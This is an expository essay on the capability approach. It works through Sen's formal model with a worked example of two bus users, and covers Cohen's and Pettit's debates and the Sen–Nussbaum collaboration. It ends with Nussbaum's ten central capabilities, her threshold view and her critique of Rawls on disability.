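Let both of them buy £35 of food and ten bus tickets. Then x is the same for both, and so is c(x), which consists of 14,000 calories and ten bus seats up two steps. Ruth can climb steps, so she can eat properly all week and travel to work and back on five days, which gives b = (7, 10). No way of using the tickets that is open to Omar turns those seats into trips, and the best he can reach is b = (7, 0). He does better if he buys taxi rides instead. With all the bundles that £70 can buy, their capability sets have these limits:

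| Days well fed | Most trips Ruth can make | Most trips Omar can make |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 14 | 7 |
| 2 | 17 | 8 |
| 0 | 20 | 10 |

Ruth can reach every combination that Omar can, and many that he can't. Omar can eat properly all week or go to work all week, but not both. He would need £105 to do what Ruth can do on £70. If the bus company removed the steps instead, he could reach exactly the same combinations as Ruth on his present income.

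Robeyns explains in the Crooked Timber blog post *Functionings and capabilities* (2014) that in Sen's earliest work each person has just one "capability", meaning the whole set Q. Other writers use the plural, with a separate capability for each functioning, and the difference has caused confusion. A list of separate capabilities could correctly say that Omar is able to feed himself and able to get to work, but only the whole set shows that he has to choose between them.

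Sen also distinguishes a person's happiness with functionings b, written h(b), from the value they place on b, written v(b). If Omar gets used to staying at home, h may rise while his functionings remain the same. This is the formal version of the cheerful man in the lecture. People may not separate goods, functionings and utility so neatly, however. Clark asked South Africans what they value and found that most would probably endorse most of the capabilities that Sen and Nussbaum mention, but that such accounts leave out many things people have reason to value. Clark concluded that the three categories overlap more than the literature suggests.

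### Fasting and starving

In ordinary consumer theory, a set of options is worth exactly as much as the best option in it. If Ruth would choose the basket with ten bus rides, she is no worse off when every other basket is taken away. Sen disagrees, and his best-known example contrasts a person who fasts with a person who starves.

In the table, Omar can make seven trips and eat properly on four days. Suppose he does this because he needs his wages, and goes hungry on the other three days. Suppose Ruth also makes seven trips and eats on four days, but because she is keeping a religious fast. Both have b = (4, 7), so an economist who recorded only what they had achieved would find them equally badly off. But Ruth could have eaten all week and made ten trips, whereas Omar would have had to give up travel to eat on the other three days.

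There are two ways to describe what Ruth has and Omar lacks. One is to value the set Q for itself, since it measures her freedom. The other, which James Foster and Sen developed in 1997, is to treat choosing as one of the functionings. Ruth's fast is then a different functioning from Omar's hunger, because nobody can fast without the option of eating. Basu and López-Calva point out that choosing is an odd functioning because it exists only in relation to the others and people can't usually pick how much of it to have. They recommend recording both the set and the point chosen from it. More options may lower someone's utility, and economists disagree about how to rank two sets when neither contains the other.

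The example matters in practice to welfare economists because a survey of what people eat would group Ruth and Omar together, and food parcels would be wasted on one of them.

### Well-being and agency

People also go without food for the sake of others. If Omar starts a hunger strike to free a prisoner, he is pursuing something he values while his own life gets worse. In *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, Sen (1984) treats well-being and agency as two perspectives on a person, neither reducible to the other. A person's *well-being* is how well their own life is going, and their *agency* is their pursuit of whatever they value, including goals that do not benefit them. For both, an economist can ask what a person has achieved and what they are free to achieve, and one of these may improve while another gets worse. If Omar discovers that he alone can save the prisoner, his freedom as an agent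 grows, but his well-being may suffer because he now has to choose between a dangerous strike and a bad conscience.

In "Rational Fools" (1977), Sen separated sympathy from commitment, which weakens the inference from what people choose to how well off they are. If news of a famine makes Ruth miserable and she feels better after giving £50, her gift may well be good for her. If she gives because she thinks she ought to, and would have felt no worse otherwise, her choice shows what she values but is little evidence of her welfare. Kaplow and Shavell would count both gifts as satisfying her preferences and so as adding to her well-being. That keeps their definition of well-being simple, but it means nobody can knowingly sacrifice their own well-being for something they care about more.

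The distinction also affects what people can ask of a government. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon, in an article that Sen discussed in 1979, imagined a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon denied that this preference makes the man's claim to help with the monument as strong as his claim to help with food. Sen usually uses "capability" to mean a person's freedom to achieve well-being, which would include the food but not the monument.

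### Cohen's objection

The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen agreed that egalitarians should look somewhere between goods and utility. But in *Equality of What? On Welfare, Goods and Capabilities*, Cohen (1993) argued that Sen had used the word "capability" for several different things. Food gives an adult the power to feed himself, whether or not he uses that power. If he does, the food also nourishes him. Food nourishes a baby too, but the baby uses no power, since a parent does the feeding. Cohen called everything goods do for people, apart from their mental reactions, "midfare", and held that capability is only a part of it. He thought that by calling it all capability, Sen had made a good life look like something people must achieve by their own efforts, a picture of the person that Cohen described as athletic.

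Sen replied in the same volume that he had not meant this, and that words such as "capability" and "achieving" had misled Cohen. On his view, other people can add to someone's freedom by doing what that person would have chosen. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, recalls Sen's example of an unconscious patient whose doctors withhold a treatment because they know she didn't want it. Her preference determines what happens even though she controls nothing at that moment.

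Pettit thinks the charge of athleticism would be damaging if it were accurate, and he defends Sen by tightening the account. Freedom requires more than happening to get what one wants, since otherwise a prisoner could free himself by coming to like prison. He is free only if he would also have got out had he wanted to, as Sen also says. Pettit adds a condition that Sen does not state, which is that getting one's way must not depend on someone else's goodwill. A servant who gets his way only while his master is in a good mood isn't free, because his preferences don't really decide anything.

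This answers the complaint about athleticism for adults. It is less convincing for the baby, who has no preference about her diet for anyone to follow, and it helps little with public health. Sen describes people as gaining freedom from malaria when a government eradicates it, but the government would have drained the swamps whatever any one resident wanted. Cohen made a similar point in 1994, and Pettit does not try to defend Sen against it. The simplest response is to say that the resident and the baby have gained a functioning. The 1985 model already has separate symbols for functionings (b) and the capability set (Q), so Sen can concede this without changing the model, provided that economists count both.

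### Rankings with gaps

Anyone who counts several functionings has to weigh them against each other, and Sen admitted in the 1979 lecture that combining capabilities into an index was a serious problem. But he thinks many comparisons need only rough weights and some need none.

Suppose the council can improve Omar's position in one of three ways. Plan A would let him eat properly on seven days and make five trips, plan B would give him five days and eight trips, and plan C four days and four trips. Plan A is better than plan C on both counts, so residents can rank them without agreeing on any weights. Compared with plan B, plan A gives him two more days of proper food but three fewer trips, so A is better if a day's food is worth more than one and a half trips. If some residents think it is worth one trip and others three, the two plans remain unranked. But if discussion brings everyone to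 accept that it is worth at least two, A ranks higher, even though they still disagree about the exact figure.

In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), Sen gives two reasons for leaving gaps in a ranking of lives. People may find, even after full reflection, that two lives are not comparable, or they may not have agreed on the weights yet. In both cases, he would use the part of the ranking they have settled instead of waiting for the rest. He cites Buridan's ass, which starved because it could not decide between two haystacks, though it could have chosen either without ranking them because either was better than nothing.

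The council may still be unable to choose between A and B if it can fund only one. It can defend either against doing nothing, but Sen gives it no reason to prefer one to the other. Cost-benefit analysis would rank them, but only with its own weights, which many of the same residents would reject. Sen has always refused to fix a list of functionings, and would rather leave the choice of functionings and their weights to public discussion.

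### Comparing societies without a picture of the perfect one

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen extends this tolerance of gaps to justice in general. According to Tampubolon, who teaches poverty studies at Manchester, Sen contrasts two traditions. Hobbes, Kant and Rawls asked what the ideal social arrangement would be, while Adam Smith, Marx and others compared the lives people lead under different institutions, aiming to remove injustices they could identify.

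Sen doubts that reasonable people would agree on what a perfectly just society is. He imagines three children quarrelling over a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is so poor that he has no other toys, and Carla spent months making it. A utilitarian will lean towards Anne, though Bob's poverty may complicate the calculation. An egalitarian will choose Bob, and a libertarian will choose Carla. All three have serious reasons, and Sen sees no guarantee that impartial people would settle on one. He also thinks that knowing the ideal would be of little use. Someone choosing between a Picasso and a Dalí gets no help from being told that the *Mona Lisa* is the best painting in the world.

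The philosopher A. John Simmons argued in 2010 that this works for paintings but not for reforms, because one reform can make another easier or harder to achieve. If the town starts a separate minibus for wheelchair users, Omar gains at once, but the bus company may then never remove the steps from its buses. This is a good reason to consider how a reform will affect later ones, but a weaker reason to demand a full theory of perfect justice, since the council can see the problem with the minibus by comparing two futures that are both far from perfect.

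Baujard and Gilardone (2015), in *Sen is not a capability theorist*, deny the common assumption that Sen's theory of justice is a version of the social welfare function W with capability sets in place of utilities. They argue that this reading keeps the structure of welfarism and changes only its inputs. The 1979 lecture supports them, since Sen already thought that a demand for equal pay could rest on the work done and not on anyone's well-being. He would therefore reject Kaplow and Shavell's proposal that an economist may define well-being as she likes so long as nothing else counts.

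Sen must therefore be willing to go against unanimous preferences in some cases, as he was in his example of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. If everyone in Ruth's town would rather have £310 than a polling station, Sen can treat that as a strong reason to close it. He can also ask whether they debated the question publicly first, and how they would get the station back if they changed their minds.

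## How Sen and Nussbaum developed the approach together

Sen had been writing about capability for seven years when he and Nussbaum began working together in 1986. Nussbaum, who was known as a scholar of Greek philosophy and tragedy, had found a similar idea in Aristotle. Neither of them describes her as having taken over Sen's theory and applied it, though short accounts often do.

### Sen's route through social choice and poverty

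Arrow's theorem had persuaded Sen that economists need to compare how well off different people are, which left him asking what they should compare. His work on poverty led to the same question. Governments usually measured poverty by counting the people with incomes below a set line. Suppose the line is £100 a week, Omar has £40 and Ruth has £95. If the government takes £5 from Omar and gives it to Ruth, the number of poor people falls from two to one, although the poorest person is now poorer. In 1976, Sen proposed a measure that also accounts for how far people fall below the line and gives the most weight to the poorest.

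In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), Sen examined the Bengal famine of 1943, which he had seen as a boy. He calculated that Bengal had more food that year than in 1941, when there was no famine. But the price of rice had risen several times over and farm labourers' wages had not kept up, so they could no longer afford to eat. Some historians think Sen underestimated the shortage. Even so, an economist who looked only at the total supply of food would not have known who was going to starve.

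Sen then shifted his focus from what people can buy to what they can do. In "Poor, Relatively Speaking" (1983), he used Adam Smith's remark that an English labourer of the 1770s would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Crocker (2008) points out in *Critique of Alternatives* that nobody in modern Costa Rica would feel that shame, and few people there could find such a shirt. People in the two societies need different goods for the same capability, appearing in public without shame. Sen could therefore say that poverty is relative when measured in goods and absolute when measured in capabilities.

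### Nussbaum's route through Aristotle

Nussbaum (1988), in *Nature, Function, and Capability*, argues that Aristotle judged political arrangements by whether they enable each person to live well. Aristotle criticised the legislator Phaleas, who wanted everyone to have equal property, for not asking what the property was for. He thought that too much wealth could make a person live worse, so Nussbaum thinks he would have objected to Rawls's assumption that people always do better with more of it. She thinks he would also have objected to utilitarianism, because he believed that badly educated people often want the wrong things. Nussbaum first gave the paper as a talk in April 1986.

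Nussbaum thinks Aristotle's better view was that a city does well only if each of its members does. He sometimes wrote instead as if a city could flourish as a whole, whatever happened to the people in it. Nussbaum remarks that by this standard the Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos was a well-shod country, since his wife had 3,000 pairs of shoes. An economist who judges a country by its average income makes the same mistake.

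Nussbaum also separates three levels of capability. A person has a *basic* capability for an activity if they could come to do it with the right training and resources. They have an *internal* capability if they have developed far enough to choose the activity when circumstances allow. They have an *external* capability if they have the internal one and nothing in their circumstances prevents the activity. Suppose Ruth cannot read but could learn to, Omar reads well, and their government bans newspapers. Ruth has only the basic capability to read a newspaper, while Omar also has the internal one. To gain the external capability, Ruth needs lessons and both of them need the government to lift the ban.

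Sen's capability set corresponds to external capabilities. It would show that neither Ruth nor Omar can read a newspaper, but not that they need different help. Sen had also used the phrase "basic capability" in 1979, but with a different meaning: a crucial ability such as moving about.

For Nussbaum, basic capabilities also determine who has a claim to help. Aristotle says that flutes should go to people who can play them, rather than to the rich or the good-looking. She extends this to education, arguing that a government acts unjustly if it fails to teach people who are able to learn. A slow learner should get more attention, just as a doctor spends more time on the sick than on the healthy.

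Aristotle used this principle to exclude women and "natural slaves", who he thought could not reason well enough to govern their own lives. Nussbaum rejects these exclusions as unjust but keeps the principle. Anyone who applies it still has to decide who is capable of what, and Aristotle misjudged this. The principle also gives little to a person whose mental disability is so severe that no amount of teaching would help. Nussbaum later took a broader view. In *Interview with Martha Nussbaum* (2003), she holds that all human beings, including people with severe mental disabilities, have dignity and are worthy of respect and citizenship.

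The most important capability in the 1988 paper is practical reason, the ability to plan and choose how to live. Nussbaum follows Aristotle and the young Marx in thinking that people eat, work and use their senses in a fully human way only when they have some choice in how they do it. She suggests this may be a reason to give hungry people cash or paid work instead of food. Economists who want to satisfy preferences often recommend cash too, because recipients know what they want, but Nussbaum's reason is that planning one's own meals is itself part of a good life.

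Anyone who uses a Greek philosopher's idea of a good life to guide politics has to explain why it should apply to other people. Nussbaum (1987), in *Non-Relative Virtues*, answers that Aristotle begins with things everyone has to deal with, such as the fear of death, bodily appetites and the sharing of limited resources. "Courage", "moderation" and "justice" at first mean only acting well in these situations, whatever that turns out to involve. She compares these words with "thunder", which people could use for a noise in the clouds before they knew what it was. Someone who thinks Zeus makes the noise and someone with a scientific explanation therefore disagree about the same thing. In the same way, a Greek who admires a proud man and a Christian who admires a humble one disagree about how people should regard their own worth.

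Nussbaum lists eight features that human lives share: death, the body, pleasure and pain, the ability to learn, practical reason, a helpless infancy, ties to other people, and humour. The body is her firmest example, because people everywhere need much the same nutrients, whatever their culture's beliefs about food. She concedes that culture shapes how people experience all of these features, and that nobody can know human nature without interpreting it. Her argument gives good reason to think that people from different cultures can debate how to live, but weaker reason to expect one answer to prove best, since two societies might have equally good ways of mourning their dead.

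### Working together in Helsinki

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum recalls that she and Sen noticed in 1986 how closely her work on Aristotle resembled his in economics. They noticed this at the World Institute for Development Economics Research (WIDER), which the United Nations University had opened in Helsinki in the mid-1980s. She traced "Non-Relative Virtues" to questions that came up at a WIDER conference that summer, and she spent the following academic year at All Souls College, Oxford, where Sen was then a professor. Her CV, the University of Chicago's *Martha C. Nussbaum*, dates her post as research adviser at WIDER from 1987 to 1993, though the encyclopedia entry *Nussbaum, Martha Craven 1947-* gives 1986 as the starting year.

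The conference dealt with values and technology, and some participants defended traditional ways of life against development. Nussbaum thanked two of them, Stephen and Frédérique Marglin, for provoking arguments "with hardly any of which they will agree". In a 1992 article, she described a speaker at a development conference who regretted that vaccination had ended the worship of an Indian goddess who protected people from smallpox.

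Sen and Nussbaum took up this dispute in their joint paper, "Internal Criticism and Indian Rationalist Traditions" (1987), arguing that people can criticise a culture by using its own resources. Western admirers of India often dwell on its religion and mysticism, but India also has long traditions of logic, mathematics and religious doubt, which Indians can draw on when they criticise a custom. The argument combines Nussbaum's method, which starts from what people already believe and tests it, with Sen's knowledge of Indian intellectual history. The argument is less helpful where a culture has few dissenters or has silenced them.

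In 1988, WIDER held a conference on how to assess the quality of life. Sen and Nussbaum edited the papers as *The Quality of Life* (1993), which brought together philosophers, economists, and sociologists who had measured living conditions in Scandinavia. In that volume, Cohen accused Sen of using "capability" for too many things. Nussbaum's chapter was a revised version of "Non-Relative Virtues", according to London Metropolitan University's *Martha Nussbaum's papers, 1972-1995*. Nussbaum and the philosopher Jonathan Glover edited a second WIDER volume, *Women, Culture, and Development* (1995).

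In her 1988 paper, Nussbaum urged Sen to be more radical. She argued that if he thought people's desires were a poor guide to how well their lives were going, he needed an objective account of which functionings make a human life good. Sen answered in "Capability and Well-Being", his chapter of *The Quality of Life*. He had earlier linked his approach to Smith and Marx, but now wrote that its strongest conceptual connections seemed to be with Aristotle, and he praised Nussbaum's account of them. He agreed that her proposal was a systematic way to fill the gaps in his approach, and he had no great objection to anyone adopting it.

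Sen accepted Nussbaum's Aristotelian account as one way to complete the capability approach, but not as the only way. He worried that a single list of functionings for a good human life might be "tremendously over-specified", and he had doubts about the kind of objectivity it involved. His main reason was that economists can use the capability approach without it. They can measure poverty by capabilities whether they think the weights should come from public debate or from Aristotle. Sen noted that his own argument about poverty resembled Nussbaum's argument about virtues, since both hold that people's aims vary less than the means they use. But he thought Aristotle's claim to have found the one correct list went much further.

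This is a good reason to keep the general approach separate from Aristotle's theory, but it doesn't answer Nussbaum's complaint. Sen had rejected desire as the standard of a good life, and he still had to say what should replace it when people disagree. He and Nussbaum returned to the question in 2003 and 2004, disagreeing in print about whether there should be a fixed list of capabilities.

In *Nussbaum's Capabilities Approach in Perspective*, Gasper (2003) recalls his earlier criticism that the emphatically Aristotelian, "top-table" style of Nussbaum's early papers might put off the people she hoped to persuade. He finds much less of this style in the work she published after research trips to India in 1997 and 1998. By then she had stopped calling herself an Aristotelian and regarded the early papers as superseded.

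### The Human Development Reports and the association

Meanwhile, Sen's ideas had reached the United Nations through Mahbub ul Haq, a Pakistani economist and a friend of Sen's since they were students in Cambridge. Haq launched the annual Human Development Reports at the UN Development Programme in 1990, with Sen's help. The first report defined human development as enlarging people's choices, and named three as essential at every level of development: to lead a long and healthy life, to acquire knowledge, and to have the resources for a decent standard of living. Haq had therefore picked out the capabilities that matter most, which Sen preferred not to do in theory. The economist Sabina Alkire traces how the reports put certain parts of Sen's approach into practice in *Why the Capability Approach?* (2005). The reports also gave governments a reason to collect figures on health and schooling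 alongside income.

Researchers on the approach began holding regular conferences in the early 2000s, including one at Cambridge in 2002 on Nussbaum's work. In 2004 they founded the Human Development and Capability Association, with Sen as its first president. Nussbaum succeeded him from 2006 to 2008, and the association then named her Founding President for life.

In *Philosophy and Economics in the Capabilities Approach*, Nussbaum (2015) complains that even development economists who work on human development have not fully absorbed what philosophers can teach them about justice, welfare, free will and emotion.

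### Who contributed what

Sen and Nussbaum agree that goods matter for what people can do with them, that desires can mislead, and that governments should give people opportunities without forcing anyone to use them. Crocker explains that they also argue for these views in a similar way. Both start with judgments people already make about what is worthwhile, compare them with general principles, and revise whichever seems less convincing. Neither tries to deduce ethics from science or metaphysics.

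Sen contributed the criticism of welfarism, the formal model of capability sets, the distinction between well-being and agency, and a way to compare lives without a complete ranking. Nussbaum contributed the three levels of capability, the central place of practical reason, and the argument that people across cultures face the same basic questions. Drawing on Aristotle, she also objected to judging lives by goods because the pursuit of wealth can make people arrogant and competitive.

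Crocker explains in *Functioning and Capability* that Nussbaum is reluctant to follow Sen in treating choice as a separate functioning. On her view, a person who decides to have supper is eating in a human way, not doing two things, eating and choosing. An economist who followed Sen could list choice beside nourishment, while one who followed Nussbaum would ask how much choice people have in each part of their lives.

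Nussbaum says that she began working on Aristotle's political thought before she knew Sen's work, and that he introduced the idea of capability into economics, not into philosophy. Some of her earlier writing supports this. In a 1980 essay she discussed Aristotle's view that a city must respect the separateness of its members, and in *The Fragility of Goodness* (1986) she studied how bad circumstances can stop good people from living well. But Sen was using "capability" in this sense by 1979, and in her 1988 paper Nussbaum cites him often and thanks him for many discussions, so by then they had influenced each other. The summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that Sen pioneered the approach and Nussbaum and others developed it significantly, is fair if "the approach" means the modern literature.

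Nussbaum also uses capabilities for a different purpose from Sen's. She said in 2003 that Sen uses them only to compare how people and countries are doing, whereas she uses them in her theory of ten central capabilities to specify what a just society owes its citizens. Sen's *The Idea of Justice*, published six years later, still sets no minimum level of capability.

Nussbaum does not think that she or Sen invented the idea. In the nineteenth century, some British liberals held that freedom required the law to let parents hire out their children's labour. The philosopher T. H. Green replied that people's freedom depends on what they are actually able to do and be, and supported compulsory schooling.

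## Nussbaum's theory of ten central capabilities

Nussbaum thinks a just government has to guarantee everyone ten kinds of opportunity. She set out this theory in *Women and Human Development* (2000) and extended it to disability, animals and relations between nations in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). She introduced it to general readers in *Creating Capabilities* (2011).

### Dignity and each person as an end

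Nussbaum starts from the idea that every person has dignity, a worth that does not depend on their talents, income or usefulness to others. Only some living conditions allow people a life worthy of that dignity. Someone in terrible conditions keeps her dignity, but Nussbaum compares it to a promissory note that nobody has honoured.

Judging lives by dignity can give a different answer from judging them by satisfaction. A child with Down's syndrome might be content without going to school, but on the dignity view she still loses something she is owed. Nussbaum points out that the American court cases that opened state schools to children with cognitive disabilities relied on dignity at crucial points.

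Nussbaum admits that "dignity" is vague and could be used inconsistently, so she does not derive everything else from it. Anyone who proposes a capability for her list has to show how it connects with entitlements that people already accept. For example, for centuries hardly anyone thought that a wife had a right to refuse sex with her husband. The case for protecting that right is that a woman without it can't be an equal citizen or worker, and that her health suffers. Nussbaum defends play in the same way. Many women do a paid job and then all the housework, which leaves them little chance of friendship or politics, and she thinks that free use of the imagination is itself part of a worthwhile life.

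Nussbaum does not derive her list directly from human nature. People are born with the capacity to become cruel, and some could learn to whistle "Yankee Doodle" while standing on their heads. Leaving these abilities undeveloped does not wrong a child, because cruelty is bad and the whistling is trivial.

Paul Formosa and Catriona Mackenzie (2014) object in *Nussbaum, Kant, and the Capabilities Approach to Dignity* that Nussbaum has not developed her idea of dignity enough for the role it plays in her theory. Its vagueness matters little when the subject is hunger or rape, but more for less obvious items on her list, such as being able to live in contact with animals and plants. An appeal to dignity will not persuade someone who doubts that a city life without animals or plants is beneath human dignity.

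Nussbaum also treats each person as an end, so nobody's capabilities matter only as a means to the success of another person or a group. Suppose Ruth's household has enough food for everyone, but her husband and sons eat first and she goes hungry. An official who treats the family as a single unit will see no problem. National averages hide even more. In her 2016 Kyoto Prize lecture, *Philosophy in the Service of Humanity*, Nussbaum notes that economists who judged countries by average income rated apartheid South Africa highly. She applies this principle even when people identify with a group. Many poor people in the Indian state of Gujarat take pride in its economic growth although they have gained little from it, and she would still judge Gujarat by what each of them can do.

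### Basic, internal and combined capabilities

Nussbaum's main example in *Creating Capabilities* is Vasanti, a poor woman in Gujarat who left a husband who beat her. Her life illustrates the three levels of capability that Nussbaum distinguished in 1988. Vasanti's *basic* capabilities included the capacity to reason and to learn a language. Both genes and a mother's nutrition during pregnancy affect how these capabilities develop.

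Vasanti acquired the *internal* capability for politics as an adult, when she learned political skills, gained confidence and lost her fear. To use it, she also needed the legal freedom to vote and speak, and a home where nobody would beat her for going to a meeting. Nussbaum now calls an internal capability together with such conditions a *combined* capability, though she used to call it an external one.

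Gujarat does better at giving people political freedom than at giving them the skills to use it. Turnout at its elections is high, as it is across India, but the state does badly at giving poor people, women and religious minorities the education and information they need to use that freedom. Nussbaum concedes that the line between internal and combined capabilities is blurred, because people learn political skills partly by taking part in politics and may lose them if they never get the chance.

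People also need to know that a capability will last. Vasanti first supported herself with a loan from her brothers, who could have demanded the money back or turned her out of the house at any moment. She then borrowed from the Self-Employed Women's Association (SEWA), an Indian organisation of poor working women. As long as she worked regularly, she could repay the loan and even save. The philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit call what she gained "capability security", and Nussbaum has adopted the idea.

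In her 1988 paper, Nussbaum based people's claims to help on their basic capabilities, so someone who could not benefit from teaching had little claim. She now sets the same goal for everyone and holds that those who need more help to reach it should get more. If a severe cognitive disability prevents someone from choosing between candidates, a guardian may vote on their behalf. Nussbaum excludes only people who have no agency at all, such as those in a permanent vegetative state.

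The guardian's vote is the least convincing part of this. A critic could say that it gives the guardian two votes and leaves Omar's sister with none. A defender could reply that candidates will then have a reason to consider people like her, which is a good argument for the policy but does not show that she is able to vote.

### The ten capabilities

Nussbaum lists these ten central capabilities:

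1. **Life:** living a life of normal length that is worth living to the end.
2. **Bodily health:** being healthy, including in having children, with enough food and decent shelter.
3. **Bodily integrity:** moving about freely, being safe from violence at home and outside it, and making one's own decisions about sex and having children.
4. **Senses, imagination and thought:** having an educated mind and using it freely in art, religion and debate, enjoying pleasures and avoiding useless pain.
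5. **Emotions:** loving, grieving and feeling justified anger, without fear stunting one's feelings.
6. **Practical reason:** working out one's own idea of a good life and planning how to live it.
7. **Affiliation:** living with other people and caring about them, and being treated as their equal, without humiliation or discrimination.
8. **Other species:** living in contact with animals, plants and nature.
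9. **Play:** laughing and enjoying leisure.
10. **Control over one's environment:** taking part in politics, and owning property and seeking work on equal terms with others.

Nussbaum keeps the wording of her list abstract so that each country can work out the details in its constitution and laws, and she treats the list as open to revision.

A government must provide these opportunities but should not usually make people take them. *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (Nussbaum, 2003) gives the example of the American Amish, who believe that taking part in politics is wrong but can still support everyone's right to vote. Children are an exception, because they need compulsory schooling to have many choices as adults. Respect is another exception. Nussbaum thinks that no government may, for example, give every citizen a penny, sell respectful treatment for a penny, and humiliate anyone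 who keeps the money.

Robeyns (2016) argues in *Capabilitarianism* that capability theorists may sometimes aim at functionings even for competent adults. People often harm their own interests through impulse or habit, and a country with generous welfare benefits may reasonably require recipients to learn the language or gain a qualification. So someone can accept the capability approach without accepting Nussbaum's restriction to capabilities as the goal for competent adults. Nussbaum can keep this restriction in her own theory, but she then has to accept that a government has done its duty to a man who ruins his health despite having good doctors and full information.

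Practical reason and affiliation have a special role because Nussbaum thinks they must shape how people enjoy the other eight. Her earlier point about letting hungry people plan their own meals also applies to a care home that feeds a resident well but never asks what he wants to eat, because the staff are treating him like an infant. Similarly, a hospital that treats a patient's illness on an open ward in front of strangers fails to support affiliation, because it restores her health without respecting her as a social being. Practical reason also organises the other capabilities more directly, since a person uses it to decide which of them to exercise and when.

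### The threshold

Nussbaum does not ask governments to maximise capabilities or to equalise them all. They have to bring every person up to a *threshold*, a minimum level, in each of the ten. She does not put this in symbols, but one could write c(i, k) for the level of capability k that person i has, and t(k) for the threshold for that capability. A society then meets her minimum only if

c(i, k) ≥ t(k) for every person i and every capability k from 1 to 10.

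Suppose that the threshold for every capability is 5. Omar scores 9 on nine capabilities but only 4 on bodily integrity, because gangs attack people like him in the street. Ruth scores exactly 5 on all ten. His average is 8.5 and hers is 5, but only he suffers an injustice. Nussbaum's judgment depends on whether a person reaches each threshold, not on the average, and she would reject the common scale that I have used to calculate it.

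Nussbaum holds that the capabilities differ in kind, so more of one does not make up for a lack of another. Constitutional rights work the same way. If a government bans a woman's religion, a court will not dismiss her case because she is rich, healthy and well housed. In *Aspiration and the Capabilities List* (2015), a talk to the Human Development and Capability Association, Nussbaum says that people who fall below a threshold suffer an injustice, not just a large loss. If a government can help some people over one threshold only by leaving others below another, she thinks it does wrong whichever it chooses.

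Each country sets its own thresholds, and Nussbaum wants them to be hard to meet but not impossible. India, for example, made schooling an enforceable constitutional right in 2010, when many of its schools were miserable and many teachers corrupt. A few states, including Kerala and Tamil Nadu, had already come close to enrolling every child in elementary school, which showed that others could too. Nussbaum thinks no country yet meets all the demands of her list.

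Nussbaum has changed her mind about how far thresholds may vary between countries. She used to say that Germany could ban antisemitic publications because of its history, but that the United States should not. Then campaigners in India attacked books about Hinduism, especially Wendy Doniger's *The Hindus*, and Nussbaum concluded that people would abuse any exception based on a country's history to suppress writing they disliked. She now defends a high and nearly uniform threshold for freedom of speech, religion and association.

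Nussbaum thinks that people have enough of some capabilities only when they have them equally. A country that gave women half a vote each would insult them, even if half a vote were enough to influence elections. She thinks religious freedom must also be equal, and that large inequalities in schooling may be unfair even when every child is above a minimum. She does not think dignity requires everyone to have the same kind of house.

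Beyond these cases, Nussbaum makes no claim about inequality above the thresholds. If everyone reached all ten thresholds and Ruth were a thousand times richer than Omar, her theory would give no reason to object to Ruth's wealth in itself. Nussbaum would object if Ruth used it to gain political influence, because large donations by rich people make other people's votes worth less.

The theory also gives limited help to a government that cannot yet bring everyone up to the thresholds. Nussbaum says it should move people closer in the meantime and spend first on whatever improves several capabilities at once. Vasanti's loan from SEWA, for example, kept her from having to return to her husband and gave her work, friends and a part in politics. Wolff and de-Shalit call such an advantage "fertile", and they call a deprivation that spreads in the same way, as her husband's violence did, a "corrosive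 disadvantage". These ideas help a government decide where to start, but not whether to help one person far below a threshold or a hundred slightly below it.

### Disability and the social contract

Nussbaum developed much of the theory by arguing against Rawls, whose theory of justice she considers the strongest available. Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, wealth or talents. Nussbaum (2003), in *Beyond the Social Contract*, tests his approach against the lives of two real people. Sesha, the daughter of the philosopher Eva Kittay, has cerebral palsy and a severe cognitive disability. She loves music and hugs her parents, but she will never walk, talk or read, and she needs others to wash, dress and feed her. Jamie Bérubé has Down's syndrome. With years of therapy and a place in an ordinary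 preschool, he developed a sly sense of humour, and his parents expected him to be able to hold a job.

Social contract theorists picture society as an agreement from which everyone expects to gain. John Locke described the people who make it as "free, equal, and independent", and Rawls described them as "fully cooperating members of society over a complete life". They have to be roughly equal in power and ability, because a much stronger party would have little reason to bargain. Someone whose care costs more than she could ever produce has nothing to offer. David Gauthier accepts that people with unusual needs therefore fall outside the moral relationships that a contract theory can justify. Rawls does not go so far, but he leaves their care to the legislature, after citizens have designed the basic institutions.

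In *Frontiers of Justice*, Nussbaum argues that contract theorists conflate the question of who designs a society's principles with the question of whom the principles are for. Sesha could not help design the principles, but that doesn't mean they should not be for her.

Rawls could also have placed knowledge of one's disabilities behind the veil of ignorance, so that people choosing principles would have to consider that they might be Sesha. Nussbaum thinks his commitment to cooperation between rough equals kept him from doing so. He also wanted to identify the worst-off by their income and wealth. If disability counted, he would need several measures, and his difference principle would lose much of its simplicity.

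Kittay has proposed adding care to Rawls's list of primary goods. Nussbaum thinks this would improve his theory but would not go deep enough. For Rawls, primary goods matter because cooperating citizens need them, so care would matter because it helps a sick citizen recover and cooperate again. That is a poor reason to care for a dying man and no reason to care for Sesha. Nussbaum instead sees people as both capable and needy, and holds that their need gives them a claim to support whether or not they produce anything.

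Far more people need care than those with lifelong disabilities. Everyone depends on others in childhood, and many do so again for years in old age. Nussbaum cites a 1998 US Department of Labor estimate that nearly one American household in four was caring at home for a relative or friend over fifty. Women do most of this work, often unpaid, and can lose jobs, friendships and the chance to take part in politics because of it. Justice for Sesha therefore includes fair treatment of the people who look after her.

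Rawls replied that theorists should first settle the central case, where everyone can cooperate, and then try to extend the answer. But he admitted that disability and the treatment of animals were "problems on which justice as fairness may fail". If it does fail, he thought, either some important questions are not questions of justice, or his theory is wrong about these.

Later Rawlsians have defended Rawls more firmly. Samuel Freeman argues that Nussbaum puts Rawls too close to Gauthier. Rawls's citizens want terms they can justify to one another as equals, and Rawls himself distinguished this from mutual advantage. When people choose the difference principle, Cynthia Stark would keep the assumption that everyone can cooperate. She would drop it later, when they decide on a guaranteed minimum for all. Any of them might then turn out to need lifelong care, so they would provide for it.

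Stark's version would give Sesha something close to what Nussbaum's threshold gives her. Stark and Nussbaum would still disagree about why she should have it, since for Nussbaum, Sesha's claim does not depend on what anybody would choose. Nussbaum's objection is therefore powerful against Rawls's own theory but weaker against contract theories in general. Her theory also leaves open the hard question of how much a government should spend on bringing Sesha closer to some of the thresholds if no amount of help would let her reach them.

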